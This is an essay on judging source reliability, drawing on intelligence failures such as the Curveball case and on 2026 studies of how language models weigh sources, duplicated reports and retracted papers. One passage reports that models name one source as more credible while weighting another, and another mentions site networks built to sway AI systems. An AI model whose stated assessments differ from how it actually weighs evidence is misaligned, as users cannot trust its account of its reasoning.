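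Professional analysts seem to read the grades much as other people do. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) showed pairs of grades to 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public, and asked how accurate, informative, trustworthy and usable such information would be. When one grade was high and the other low, both groups mostly gave the two about equal weight, although the source's grade counted for more in ratings of trustworthiness. An earlier experiment had suggested that people answer less consistently when the grades conflict, but that pattern disappeared when Kelly and colleagues used a different measure of consistency. Their participants saw only the grades, whereas an analyst at work would also see the report.

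Irwin and Mandel conclude that such grading methods "mask rather than effectively guide subjectivity", and propose flexible guidelines suited to the context. Samet suggested nearly the opposite, a single number for the probability that the report is true. Either proposal would help with the vague labels, but not if an agency never investigates the source.

### Curveball

In October 2002, American agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them. In earlier estimates, they had said only that it could have such weapons. They changed their judgment largely because of an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who had made his story up. According to the Silberman-Robb commission's *Case Study*, the Pentagon's human intelligence service passed on almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001.

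A foreign intelligence service questioned Curveball and sent the results to the Pentagon. It would not let Americans question him, and claimed that he refused to speak to them and knew no English. Curveball said he had been present at an accident with a biological agent that killed several coworkers, and in May 2000 one American official did meet him, to check him for signs of exposure or vaccination. The findings were inconclusive, but the official noticed that Curveball had a hangover and spoke excellent English.

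Nobody did the work that a source reliability grade requires, which *Case Study* describes as confirming that a source has the access he claims, testing his reliability and motives, and making sure that no hostile service controls him. The Pentagon's service saw itself as only a "conduit" and thought that validating sources was the analysts' job. But analysts could judge only the content of the reports, which was detailed, technically sound and consistent with their other information. Contractors confirmed that the design would work.

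This justified a credibility grade at most. The October estimate nevertheless described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies "deemed credible". The commission thought the word apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible, but an official would naturally take it as a judgment of Curveball himself.

The analysts also believed Curveball because his story fitted their expectations. Wald (2006), a member of the commission, wrote in *Analysts and Policymakers* that they had in effect reversed the burden of proof by wanting proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. This made contrary evidence easy to explain away. In 2001, two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the path that Curveball's trailers supposedly used. Analysts set this aside, speculating that the wall might be a temporary structure Iraq had put up to deceive American intelligence.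 A second source also seemed to confirm Curveball's story, but he later retracted his account.

Some CIA operations officers had serious doubts about Curveball, but these were expressed more weakly as they reached senior officials. In the fall of 2002, a representative of the foreign service had lunch with the chief of the CIA division that dealt with it. By the chief's account, the representative called Curveball "crazy", said that he might be a fabricator, and warned that the service would officially deny having said so. One of the chief's subordinates then wrote to senior officers that Curveball had perhaps been "embellishing, a bit". At a heated meeting on December 19, she argued that the CIA should not rely on him at all. An analyst from the agency's weapons center defended him and apparently won. The next day, an aide wrote in a memo to brief Deputy Director John McLaughlin that the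 agencies had judged Curveball credible "after an exhaustive review". The aide did mention "legitimate questions" about him, and added further down that the foreign service might be downgrading its own view.

The accounts conflict after that. The division chief told the commission he had warned McLaughlin in person, and had warned Director George Tenet by phone the night before Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations on February 5, 2003. McLaughlin did not remember such a meeting, and Tenet said Curveball had not come up. *Case Study* finds that the criticism "grew less pointed when expressed in writing" and as it rose through the CIA. It finds no evidence that anyone told Powell about the doubts, and he used Curveball's claims in his speech.

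Part of the trouble was that few people knew both how weak a source Curveball was and how much depended on him. The division chief thought the lunch conversation was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other evidence. The analysts knew how heavily they relied on Curveball but trusted what he said.

Fairly ordinary checks exposed him. After the invasion, investigators spoke to people he had named as participants in the mobile program, and they all denied knowing about it. The supposed designers had never heard of him. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year his office supposedly began the program. By January 2004 the CIA had travel records confirming that he was outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 people. When the CIA was finally allowed to question him in March 2004, he could not or would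 not explain the six-foot wall at the site, Djerf al-Naddaf, which would have stopped the trailers from getting in or out.

None of these checks required knowledge of biological weapons. The travel records might have been hard to get before the war, but analysts had known about the wall since 2001. They could also have thought more about his motive. The CIA later suspected that he had invented the story to win asylum. The officer who argued against him in December 2002 had already noticed that he became less helpful once he no longer needed help resettling.

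### A source whose claims are half absurd

The agencies made a different mistake with another defector, who had worked as a chemist in Iraq. He said Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon, which analysts recognized as absurd. They also doubted his claim that mobile laboratories had begun making tons of the nerve agent VX in 1998, since such laboratories were unlikely to have the capacity. But they rated his reporting "moderately credible" and accepted his claim that Iraq had stabilized VX. According to *Case Study*, information from him went into the October 2002 estimate. After the war, an analyst who reviewed his reports said half seemed credible and half preposterous.

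Because one man made all the claims, each absurd one is also evidence about whether to believe the others, and dropping only the preposterous half ignores that evidence. Suppose an analyst starts out 80 percent sure that the chemist is honest and well informed, and thinks that otherwise he is a fabricator. If an honest source would make such an absurd claim 2 percent of the time and a fabricator 50 percent of the time, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 25 in favor of fabrication, and it lowers the probability that the chemist is honest and well informed from 80 percent to about 14 percent.

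That affects everything else he reported. Suppose an honest source would report that Iraq had stabilized VX with probability 0.6 if it was true and 0.05 if it was false, and a fabricator would report it with probability 0.4 either way. If h is the probability that the source is honest, the likelihood ratio of the report is

L = (0.6h + 0.4(1 − h)) / (0.05h + 0.4(1 − h))

The report is useful evidence if h is 0.8, which makes L about 4.7, but almost worthless if h is 0.14, which makes L about 1.2. An analyst who deletes the absurd claims and leaves h at 0.8 discards the best evidence about the source. The deletions also make the source look better than he is, because only plausible claims are left. A fabricator who knows what his listeners expect will have plenty of plausible claims.

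A mistake in a report doesn't always mean that the source made it up. Analysts also had a report that Iraq had built a castor oil factory that could make the nerve agent sarin. Castor beans can be used to make ricin but not sarin, so the analysts took the report to mean that the factory could produce both. *Case Study* says that such corrections may be reasonable when a source lacks technical knowledge, but that this one went too far. The chemist didn't have that excuse, because he was supposed to know about nerve agents.

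It also helps to look at everything a source has said. Another source reported on Iraq's missiles and its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. That range should have raised suspicion, because Iraq kept these programs strictly apart and few people would have known about all of them. But each analyst saw only the reports on his own subject, so nobody noticed. An AI assistant could avoid this fairly easily by reading a sample of what the same author or publisher has written on other subjects.

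### The grades that language models apply without saying so

Language models give some sources more weight than others even when nobody asks them to grade the sources. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with twelve models, two from each of six providers: GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano from OpenAI, Llama 3 models from Meta, Phi-4 models from Microsoft, Mistral models, Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, and models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model. All of them were fairly small, and much stronger models were in use by the end of 2026.

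In the main experiments, a model read two texts with the same meaning, each labeled with a different source, and picked the better one. For news, it had to say which story met higher journalistic standards. Other versions used research papers labeled with journals or conferences, and products labeled with online stores. Khan and colleagues controlled for the order of the texts, so if the model consistently picked one source, it must have done so because of the source's name.

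Several models, especially the larger ones, had strong source preferences, and those models tended to agree with each other. Some preferences were sensible. *The New England Journal of Medicine* won 96 percent of its comparisons when its name was on health and medical papers, but only 19 percent when it was on computer vision papers. Other results are hard to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80 percent of the time when it was identified by name, but only 53 percent when it was identified by its X handle. Models also reacted differently to a publisher's age and its founding year, which convey the same information.

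Khan and colleagues then used real articles about 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that presents coverage from the left, center and right side by side. For each event, the model picked one of three articles. Its choices changed substantially when it could see the sources. When the researchers swapped the source names between articles, the model's choices partly followed the names, so it picked a right-leaning article more often when the article carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the model not to favor any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened its preference for left-leaning and centrist articles.

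A different kind of instruction worked better. When GPT-4.1 Nano chose between Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest one 48.4 percent of the time, and 70 percent when told to put price first. The two tasks are too different for a firm conclusion, but it may be easier to give a model a new criterion than to make it ignore one it already has. Khan and colleagues did not measure whether the preferences made the choices better or worse, and they note that some preferences could help users find good sources.

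Models might simply have learned the reputations of particular publishers. To rule this out, *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) used made-up sources. The researchers tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model saw two tables that described the same fictional person, place or thing but disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth, and had to say which value was right. The researchers measured how much adding a source to each table changed the probability of an answer.

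The models gave most weight to government agencies, then to newspapers, and least to private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 ranked both agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media accounts. All 13 tended to favor newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. According to Schuster and colleagues, earlier studies had found that models also favor text that is more relevant to the question, appears more often or was written by a language model.

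But repetition easily overturned this preference. When the table from one social media account appeared twice, every model favored it over a government agency's table. Repetition shifted the preference by an average of 30 percentage points. Naming two different accounts above a single copy shifted it by only 6 points, although two accounts are better evidence than one account repeated. This matters on the web, where many pages are copies of others.

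Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. They had more success when they further trained Gemma 3 4B, a small model, to answer the same way whether or not a table was repeated. Together with an instruction to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by nearly 80 percent.

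The right response to two such tables would often have been that the question had no answer, the equivalent of an F6. Most models seldom chose this option when the researchers offered it. When the tables had no sources, the OLMo-2 models gave it an average probability of 1 percent or less, compared with 59 percent for Qwen2.5 32B. All of these models had to answer without reasoning first, so a current assistant that reasons at length might do better.

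Observing how a model uses sources is a better guide to its preferences than asking it about them. Schuster and colleagues also asked the models which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model named the opposite source from the one it had favored when resolving conflicts. Khan and colleagues found similar mismatches. An assistant could therefore print a sensible grade beside each source and still weigh the sources differently.

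### How an assistant could grade openly

An assistant could assess each important source under four headings: its access to the facts, its record on this subject, its motive for making the claim, and how it found out. For the export question, the results might look like this (the entries are invented).

| Source | Access | Record on this subject | Motive | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry statement that no restrictions are planned | Makes the decision | Denied two earlier restrictions shortly before announcing them | Wants to prevent panic buying | None given |
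| Trade journal article about late licenses | Talks to exporters every week | Right about four of the last five changes | Sells subscriptions to traders | Interviews with three named exporters |
| Post by a self-described customs broker | Unverified | None | Unknown | Photograph of a rejected application |

A single letter grade would summarize the ministry's row poorly. Suppose the ministry denies planning restrictions 90 percent of the time when it is planning them and 98 percent of the time when it is not. A denial then barely favors no restrictions, with a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. But if the ministry says that it is planning restrictions, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.02, or 5, in favor of restrictions. The same source deserves far more weight when it says something against its own interest, so the assistant has to grade each source separately for each claim instead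 of once per website.

When a source has no record, the assistant can check incidental details, as the investigators eventually did with Curveball. If the broker says he works at a particular port, the assistant can find out whether that port handles the metal, and it can compare his photograph with the ministry's official form. If the details are wrong, the assistant should lower the grade for the rest of the post too, as the analysts should have done with the chemist.

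Software can also keep the two Admiralty grades separate better than people can. In Samet's study, 24 of the 37 captains said they could not truly make the two judgments independently. An assistant could assess the source in one model run, without the new claim, and the claim in another, without the source's name, then combine the results. The separation would be imperfect, since a model may recognize a famous newspaper from its style. It would also take extra computing time, and it is uncertain how much accuracy it would add.

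An assistant can use both Samet's single number and the flexible judgment that Irwin and Mandel prefer. It can tell the user in a sentence why it trusts the trade journal, and also record a probability that the article is correct. Developers can later check whether about 80 percent of the reports it rated 0.8 turned out to be true. They also need to test whether the grades affect the answer, for example by swapping the source names, as Khan and colleagues did, and seeing whether the conclusion changes along with the grades.

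Investigating every page this thoroughly would waste effort. Wald proposed that agencies set different thresholds of certainty and reliability depending on how officials will use a finding. Similarly, an assistant should spend most of its effort on the sources its answer depends on, especially when the user is about to make a decision where a mistake could do serious harm. A wrong restaurant review does little harm, so it needs less checking than Curveball's reports, which were the main support for a claim that helped to justify a war.

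### Whether grades turn into a blacklist

The main objection to explicit grades is that they favor established publishers. A new website has no record, so it gets a poor grade, the assistant stops reading it, and it never builds a record. If many assistants share the same grades, one assistant's misjudgment of a publisher could lead all of them to stop reading it. Institutions can also be wrong in ways that outsiders notice first. Schuster and colleagues think that trust in institutions is generally good, but they warn that special interests can capture institutions and that marginalized people are sometimes more credible than the institutional view. After a factory accident, for instance, a worker's post might be accurate even though the company and the local authorities deny what it says.

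But an assistant without explicit grades does not treat newcomers equally either. The experiments suggest that it already favors institutions and popular publishers, and neither its users nor the publishers can see or challenge the ranking. A publisher can dispute a written grade by showing that the record behind it is wrong. The assistant should use grades to decide how much a report counts, but still read and cite sources with low grades.

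It also has to keep "unknown" separate from "unreliable", as the Admiralty Code does with F and E. A simple way to do this is Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating a success rate from a few cases:

estimated reliability = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of the source's past claims that the assistant has checked, and k is the number of those that were right. A source with no record starts at 0.50, while one that was wrong eight times out of eight gets 0.10. A new source that is right three times in a row gets 0.80, more than the 0.60 given to an established newspaper that was right 60 times out of 100.

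Three correct claims are weak evidence, though, and a source that reports truthfully in order to deceive could earn a good grade this way. The assistant should give more credit for claims that were hard to get right, and keep a separate record of a source's accuracy on each subject. An unknown source can also earn trust through its method. The customs broker's photograph, if genuine, may be better evidence than a newspaper article that quotes an unnamed official.

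These measures only partly answer the objection. An assistant can't read everything, so a source with a low grade may rank too far down the list to be read. To prevent this, the assistant could reserve perhaps two of every ten pages it reads for relevant sources it has never graded. Many of those pages will be useless, so users in a hurry will get slightly worse answers.

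## Tracing reports to a common origin and withdrawing bad ones

A grade applies to one report, but people are usually convinced by several reports that agree. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if they all come from a single source. Before the Iraq war, President Bush received short items about Iraqi weapons in the President's Daily Brief. *Case Study*, a chapter of the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), says the "daily drumbeat" of items on one topic gave an impression of confirming evidence even when they all came from the same source. In a letter at the front of the report, the commissioners told Bush that "repetition of questionable data" was one reason his briefings had overstated the case.

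Analysts, too, often couldn't tell whether a series of CIA reports came from one person or several, because most reports didn't show it. The agency had good reasons to hide its sources' identities, but this also hid when they were repeated. In September 2004 it introduced fuller source descriptions, which the commission expected to help.

Circular reporting occurs when a claim returns to someone who already has it. Suppose one government hears a rumor about export restrictions and passes it to an ally, who mentions it to a third country. If the third country reports it back to the first government, that government seems to have foreign confirmation of a rumor it passed on itself.

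Similarly, one judgment can depend on the evidence for another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been starting to think Iraq did not have much of a chemical program. They changed their minds after reports came in from Curveball, the fabricator behind the judgment on biological weapons. They reasoned that if Iraq was hiding a biological program, it was probably hiding a chemical one too. Officials saw two findings, although much of the confidence in the chemical finding came from the biological one.

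### What dependent reports are worth

In the export example, a report that a trader's license is late has a likelihood ratio of 3. If five reporters each pick a different trader and all five licenses are late, the ratios multiply to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243. The odds of restrictions rise from 1:4 to 243:4, a probability of 98 percent. But if five newspapers retell one trader's story, the last four add nothing, so the likelihood ratio is still 3 and the probability is 43 percent.

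Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for k reports whose errors follow a normal distribution, vary equally and have a correlation of ρ with one another. Together they are worth n independent reports, where

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If n reports agree and each alone has a likelihood ratio of 3, their combined ratio is 3^n. The table applies this to five reports.

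| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent reports | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 243 | 98% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 15.6 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 6.2 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 3.7 | 48% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 43% |

Even a modest correlation removes most of the apparent support. Adding more reports soon stops helping, because n can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.25, a thousand reports are worth slightly less than four independent ones. The formula also slightly overestimates the value of yes-or-no reports. Shao and colleagues calculated exact values for three agreeing reports from one source, each with a 65 percent chance of being right. At a correlation of 0.3, the three reports are worth 1.70 independent ones, whereas the formula gives 1.88.

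An analyst may not know whether five reports are copies. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 percent chance that all five repeat one trader's story. Suppose also that the reporters would have written about licenses that arrived on time. If no restrictions are coming, five independent reports of delays have a probability of 0.2^5, or 0.00032, while five copies of one such report have a probability of 0.2. In that case, five matching reports are probably copies, even though copying seemed unlikely at first. Allowing for a 1 percent chance of copying lowers the combined likelihood ratio from 243 to about 36, and allowing for a 10 percent chance lowers it to 6.4.

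### A fabricator whose reports stayed in the files

A source connected with the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein, told the Pentagon's human intelligence service that Iraq had mobile facilities for making biological weapons. His account initially seemed to corroborate Curveball's. In May 2002 the service decided that he had made things up and issued a fabrication notice to warn other agencies.

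The service did not recall, or formally withdraw, his reports, and it did not attach the notice to them electronically. An analyst who found one of them in the files that summer would have seen no warning on it. She would have had to remember the notice and realize that the report came from the same man, which was not always obvious from the text.

Within months, analysts were using his reports again. His claims went into the October 2002 estimate and then into Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003. One of the service's division chiefs, who knew about the fabrication notice, attended both meetings held to check the speech, on February 2 and 3. He later said he had not realized that the information under discussion came from that source.

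Reviewers disagreed about how much harm this did. The CIA's postwar review found that sources linked to the exile group had a "negligible" effect on the overall assessments. A Senate committee called the use of the information "a serious error", according to the news report *C.I.A. Said to Find No Hussein Link to Terror Chief*, while five Republican members wrote that the group's information had played little role. Both views may be right, since the agencies would probably have reached the same conclusion without him, but he made it look better supported than it was.

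The Pentagon's service has since taken steps to reissue a fabricator's old reports with the warning attached. This requires every report to carry a permanent code for its source, which need not reveal his name, so that a computer can find everything he supplied. The agency also needs a list of everyone who received each report and a record of the finished documents that used it. In 2005 the agencies still had no electronic way to trace finished documents to their sources, so they struggled to correct papers and briefings that officials had already read.

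Someone also has to be responsible for deciding whether to withdraw a report, and be able to warn readers before the decision is final. By the end of October 2003, CIA analysts in Iraq had concluded that Curveball's reporting was all false, but the agency recalled it only after questioning him in March 2004. It waited partly because managers worried about how a retreat would look. Temporarily labeling his reports as under review would have committed them to much less than a recall.

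Recalling a report should also prompt a review of any grade it helped to raise. When the exile group's source was discredited in May 2002, Curveball lost an apparent confirmation, so his own credibility needed to be reassessed. But a withdrawal is not normally evidence that the claim is false. If a report had a likelihood ratio of 3, withdrawing it resets the ratio to 1, not 1/3, and the odds return to what they were before the report arrived.

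### How language models treat copies

Copying is common in news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9 percent of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher, because their sample held only about 28 percent of the full collection and many copies were outside it. Of the 150 matched pairs they examined, 52 were news agency stories, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated and eight reproduced a press release. Most of the rest were false matches caused by standard text such as login pages.

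Metales and colleagues then gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, with reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows the percentage of claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies with a note that they are reprints | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 74 | 34 |
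| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 82 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 100 |

The two small models, Llama and phi4, treated copies as confirmation and did not respond to the note. Gemini Flash accepted almost any claim after reading it once. Gemini Pro's rise from 64 to 76 percent could be chance, but it accepted every claim when the wording varied, and changing the wording is very easy. With the note, it wrongly rejected every claim supported by three reprints, which should count as much as one report. It rejected true claims too, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning.

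The models could not know whether these claims were true, so "unsure" was often the most sensible answer. When Metales and colleagues allowed that answer, phi4 gave it for 68 percent of the claims after one report but only 4 percent after three copies. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier test called GroupQA, in which paraphrases of one argument could change a model's belief more readily than the same number of different documents.

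Newer models can handle dependence between reports very well if they are told how strong it is. Shao and colleagues gave four models 2,976 puzzles, each with six reports from two sources, and stated how reliable and how dependent the reports were. When reports from the same source erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability. When instructed to count each source only once, they did so every time, and their answers were typically about 21 percentage points off. The same instruction slightly helped GPT-6 Luna, which often failed to follow it exactly. It hurt Claude Haiku 5.5 when the reports were independent and helped when they were pure copies. A blanket rule against double counting can therefore discard good evidence, but an assistant reading web pages isn't told how dependent they are.

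Models may also fail to use what they know about a common origin. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested this with medical trials, which often produce several papers each. In one case, GPT-5.5 read the main report of a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. When asked which of two further papers came from an independent trial, it answered correctly ten times out of ten. The other paper was a later analysis of the original trial. In separate conversations, GPT-5.5 received that paper and had to weigh the evidence for the drug. It marked the paper as independent corroboration five times out of five. The same happened with two other treatments, although GPT-5.5 handled exact repeats correctly.

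In two later cases, Krishna and colleagues labeled the papers by trial and prompted the models to combine evidence trial by trial. GPT-5.5's error rate fell from four in five to zero, and it still gave weight to the independent trials. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, made the error every time even with the labels. Five cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is, but they suggest that an assistant should group papers by trial before it weighs the evidence.

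### Retracted papers in AI answers

Scientific journals publicly retract papers, and a database called Retraction Watch lists the retractions, but copies of the papers often carry no notice of the retraction. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers. For 79 percent of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction.

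Gracia also showed five models the original and corrected wording of 59 passages of European Union law and asked which version applied. They were right 53 percent of the time, which is close to guessing. When each passage carried its date and a label saying whether it was the original or the correction, the four larger models (Mistral Small 3.2, Mistral Medium 3.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B) were right 99 to 100 percent of the time. The labels made the test easy, but the result suggests that attaching the notice to the text, which the Pentagon's service had failed to do in 2002, solves much of the problem.

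A model's training isn't a reliable source of information about retractions. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models without web access on 161 high-profile retracted papers. The share wrongly described as not retracted was 82 percent for GPT OSS 120B, 84 percent for Gemma 3 27B and 88 percent for DeepSeek R1. Often the answer was just that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction. Only about one in 900 answers about full papers that had not been retracted wrongly described the paper as retracted.

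Web access helps less than one might expect. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025, asking five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are marketed to researchers, did not answer all five correctly for any paper. When asked for an overview of a topic, the tools included the retracted paper without a warning in two (Microsoft Copilot) to eight (SciSpace) of the 15 cases. The scoring was strict, since an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" counted as wrong.

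*AI misuse of retracted literature*, a 2025 study by Yao and colleagues, used 93 questions, each based on a retracted stem cell paper. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted papers in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. DeepSeek's low number may reflect finding fewer of the papers rather than caution, because ChatGPT was also the best at finding the paper a question referred to.

The librarian aarontay reports in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* that Elicit's paper search, Ai2 Scholar QA and several deep research products flagged a well-publicized retraction. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a benchmark score that would penalize a system for using retracted work as support without a warning. Developers could compute the score from public records.

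### Building tracing and recall into an assistant

An assistant could trace and recall reports in six steps:

1. Split each page into separate claims, and save the passage behind each one. An article may take one claim from a press release and establish another by telephone, so its claims can have different origins.
2. Follow each claim back through links, agency credits, dataset names and trial registration numbers, until it reaches someone who observed the event or the trail ends.
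3. Group the claims that share an origin, including reprints and rewritten versions.
4. Weigh the groups instead of the pages, and keep any extra detail that a later version adds. If two groups are partly dependent, count them as fewer than two.
5. Record which conclusions rest on which origins, including conclusions that rest on earlier conclusions. The assistant can then also detect when one of its own old summaries has come back to it as a source.
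6. Check the origins regularly against retraction databases and publishers' corrections. If one fails, recalculate every conclusion that used it and send a corrected summary to everyone who received the old one.

On the export question, suppose the assistant finds eight pages about late licenses. Five newspapers carry the same agency story, which quotes exporter A. A trade journal interviewed exporters A, B and C, and two websites published machine-written versions of its article. The eight pages fall into two groups of copied text, but they describe three exporters with late licenses. If the journal chose its exporters without regard to their licenses, the combined likelihood ratio is 27 and the probability of restrictions is 87 percent. Counting each page as separate evidence would have given a ratio of 6,561 and a probability of almost 100 percent.

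A week later, exporter A admits that he never applied for a license. According to the record, all eight pages repeat his claim, and both the forecast and some advice to buy extra stock rest partly on it. The assistant removes A as a source, keeps B and C, and sends out a revised probability of 69 percent. If it had recorded only pages, it would have had to guess how much of the journal's article to discard.

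Grouping reports by origin can be partly automated. Metales and colleagues used a text-similarity method that linked 92 percent of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of 600 articles that three language models had rewritten. They then compared the names, dates, figures and quotations in pairs of articles, and treated the later article as a copy if fewer than 40 percent of its details were new. This caught 81 to 91 percent of the rewrites, depending on which model wrote them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

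With both methods in place, Metales and colleagues planted claims in real news articles and showed phi4 one report from each group. It accepted 14 percent of the rewritten false claims, down from 67 percent, while its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of false claims fell by about as much, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points, because repetition had made it more likely to accept those too.

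The software should not decide whether to accept a claim by requiring a fixed number of origins, such as two. If it catches each copy 92 percent of the time, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92^10, or 57 percent, and a missed copy is counted as a second origin. Someone can fool the rule by publishing more copies. The rule also rejects true stories that only one outlet has reported.

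The way text is divided into records can also change how much weight a model gives it. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small models the same 160 words as either one record or four. Splitting a single document into four records increased its influence by 10 to 33 percentage points, while merging four separate sources into one record reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points. An assistant that cuts long documents into passages could therefore accidentally give a long report extra weight.

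Reissuing summaries reduces users' privacy, because the assistant must keep a record of who asked what. That is reasonable for a company or ministry that keeps such records anyway. A casual user might prefer a link that shows whether an old answer is still valid.

### Where tracing breaks down

Ordinary journalism is the hardest case for the software. A reporter who rewrites a press release usually adds names and figures, so the article looks new. Among 63 pairs of articles that shared a source, comparing names and figures caught only 17 percent. Grouping reports by origin also does almost nothing against publishers who agree on a false story without copying each other, which networks of sites built to influence AI systems could do. In the test with planted claims, phi4 accepted 62 percent of these false claims without grouping and 61 percent with it.

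Liu and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the origins of reports from text alone if the same words could have come from different origins. For example, if two newspapers each quote an unnamed exporter with a late license, they may have spoken to one person or to two, and the assistant would have to ask the reporters to find out.

Treating partly independent reports as a single report is also a mistake. Two papers that analyze the same customs dataset share any errors in the data, but each can make its own errors in the analysis, so together they should count for more than one report but less than two. Wrongly labeling reports as having a common origin can badly mislead a model that trusts such labels. When Metales and colleagues described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 100 percent to 36 percent.

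An assistant may not learn that a source has been withdrawn or corrected. A user may upload a PDF saved before the paper was retracted, so the assistant has to look up the paper's current status rather than rely on the file. Most web pages have no equivalent of Retraction Watch. Newspapers correct articles without telling the sites that copied them, and many false posts just disappear.

When the assistant can't trace two reports any further, it can calculate the probability both for a shared source and for separate sources. For the two newspapers, the likelihood ratio is 3 if they quote the same exporter, which makes the probability of restrictions 43 percent, and 9 if they quote different ones, which makes it 69 percent. If the assistant considered a shared source and separate sources equally likely before reading the articles, the combined ratio is 4 and the probability is 50 percent.

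## How controlled sources use true reports to win trust

Tracing a claim to its origin doesn't help if the person at the origin works for an opponent. Intelligence officers call such a person a controlled source. He appears independent but passes on what the opponent wants. Much of what he supplies is true, because anyone who checked his reports would soon drop him if he lied every time. Officers call this true material "feed". Time's *The CIA* describes the usual order, in which the agent hands over real secrets until the other side accepts him and then starts supplying false material. Grading a source by how often he has been right can therefore help the opponent.

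### The Double-Cross system

During the Second World War, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, took over German spies in Britain and had them keep reporting to Germany under its direction. In *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, Masterman (1972) claims that MI5 thus "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system" in Britain from the fall of France in 1940 until British armies returned there in 1944. Masterman, an Oxford don, ran the committee that supervised the agents' messages, and he wrote the book in 1945 as a secret official report. He had an interest in making the work look good, but he also describes its missed chances.

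The group was called the Twenty Committee because the Roman numeral XX is a double cross. It met every week from January 1941 to May 1945. HistoryNet quotes its first instructions as "to keep our agents sufficiently well fed with accurate information". No message could go to Germany without written approval. For each true item, the committee weighed the damage it might do against what the agent might later achieve if the Germans trusted him.

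An agent could also lose the Germans' confidence by refusing to answer. If they asked an agent with aeronautical training about a certain aircraft, and he was well placed to find out, he had to tell them something. MI5 couldn't decide by itself what he should say. Masterman points out that if it gave the Germans the location of an aircraft factory and they bombed it a week later, it could hardly expect to go on running agents. The directors of intelligence took the final responsibility for these decisions.

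Building up an agent took months and often years, during which he was a liability. But the harm was usually modest, and many agents became established "without giving away anything especially secret or important". MI5's *Agent GARBO* gives an example of the best kind of item, which only looked valuable, from November 1942, when the Allies landed in North Africa. Garbo was the code name of Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard whose network of subagents was invented. One of these invented subagents reported that a convoy had left the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. MI5 had the letter containing this report postmarked well before the landings and timed it to arrive too late to be of use, but the Germans were still delighted with it.

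The agents also got small details right. If the Germans told one to inspect factories in Wolverhampton, MI5 sent him or, if it couldn't, a substitute, so that his report would describe what a real spy would have seen. Investigators exposed Curveball by checking incidental details, but these agents would probably have passed the same check.

Officers of the Abwehr, German military intelligence, also had a reason not to examine the agents they ran too closely. Their own prestige depended on how good those agents seemed. When Berlin doubted an agent, his German spymaster defended him. Masterman noticed a milder form of the same attachment among British case officers. The British had secret sources that showed them which reports were passed on to Berlin and whether Berlin believed them, so they knew how much the Germans trusted each agent.

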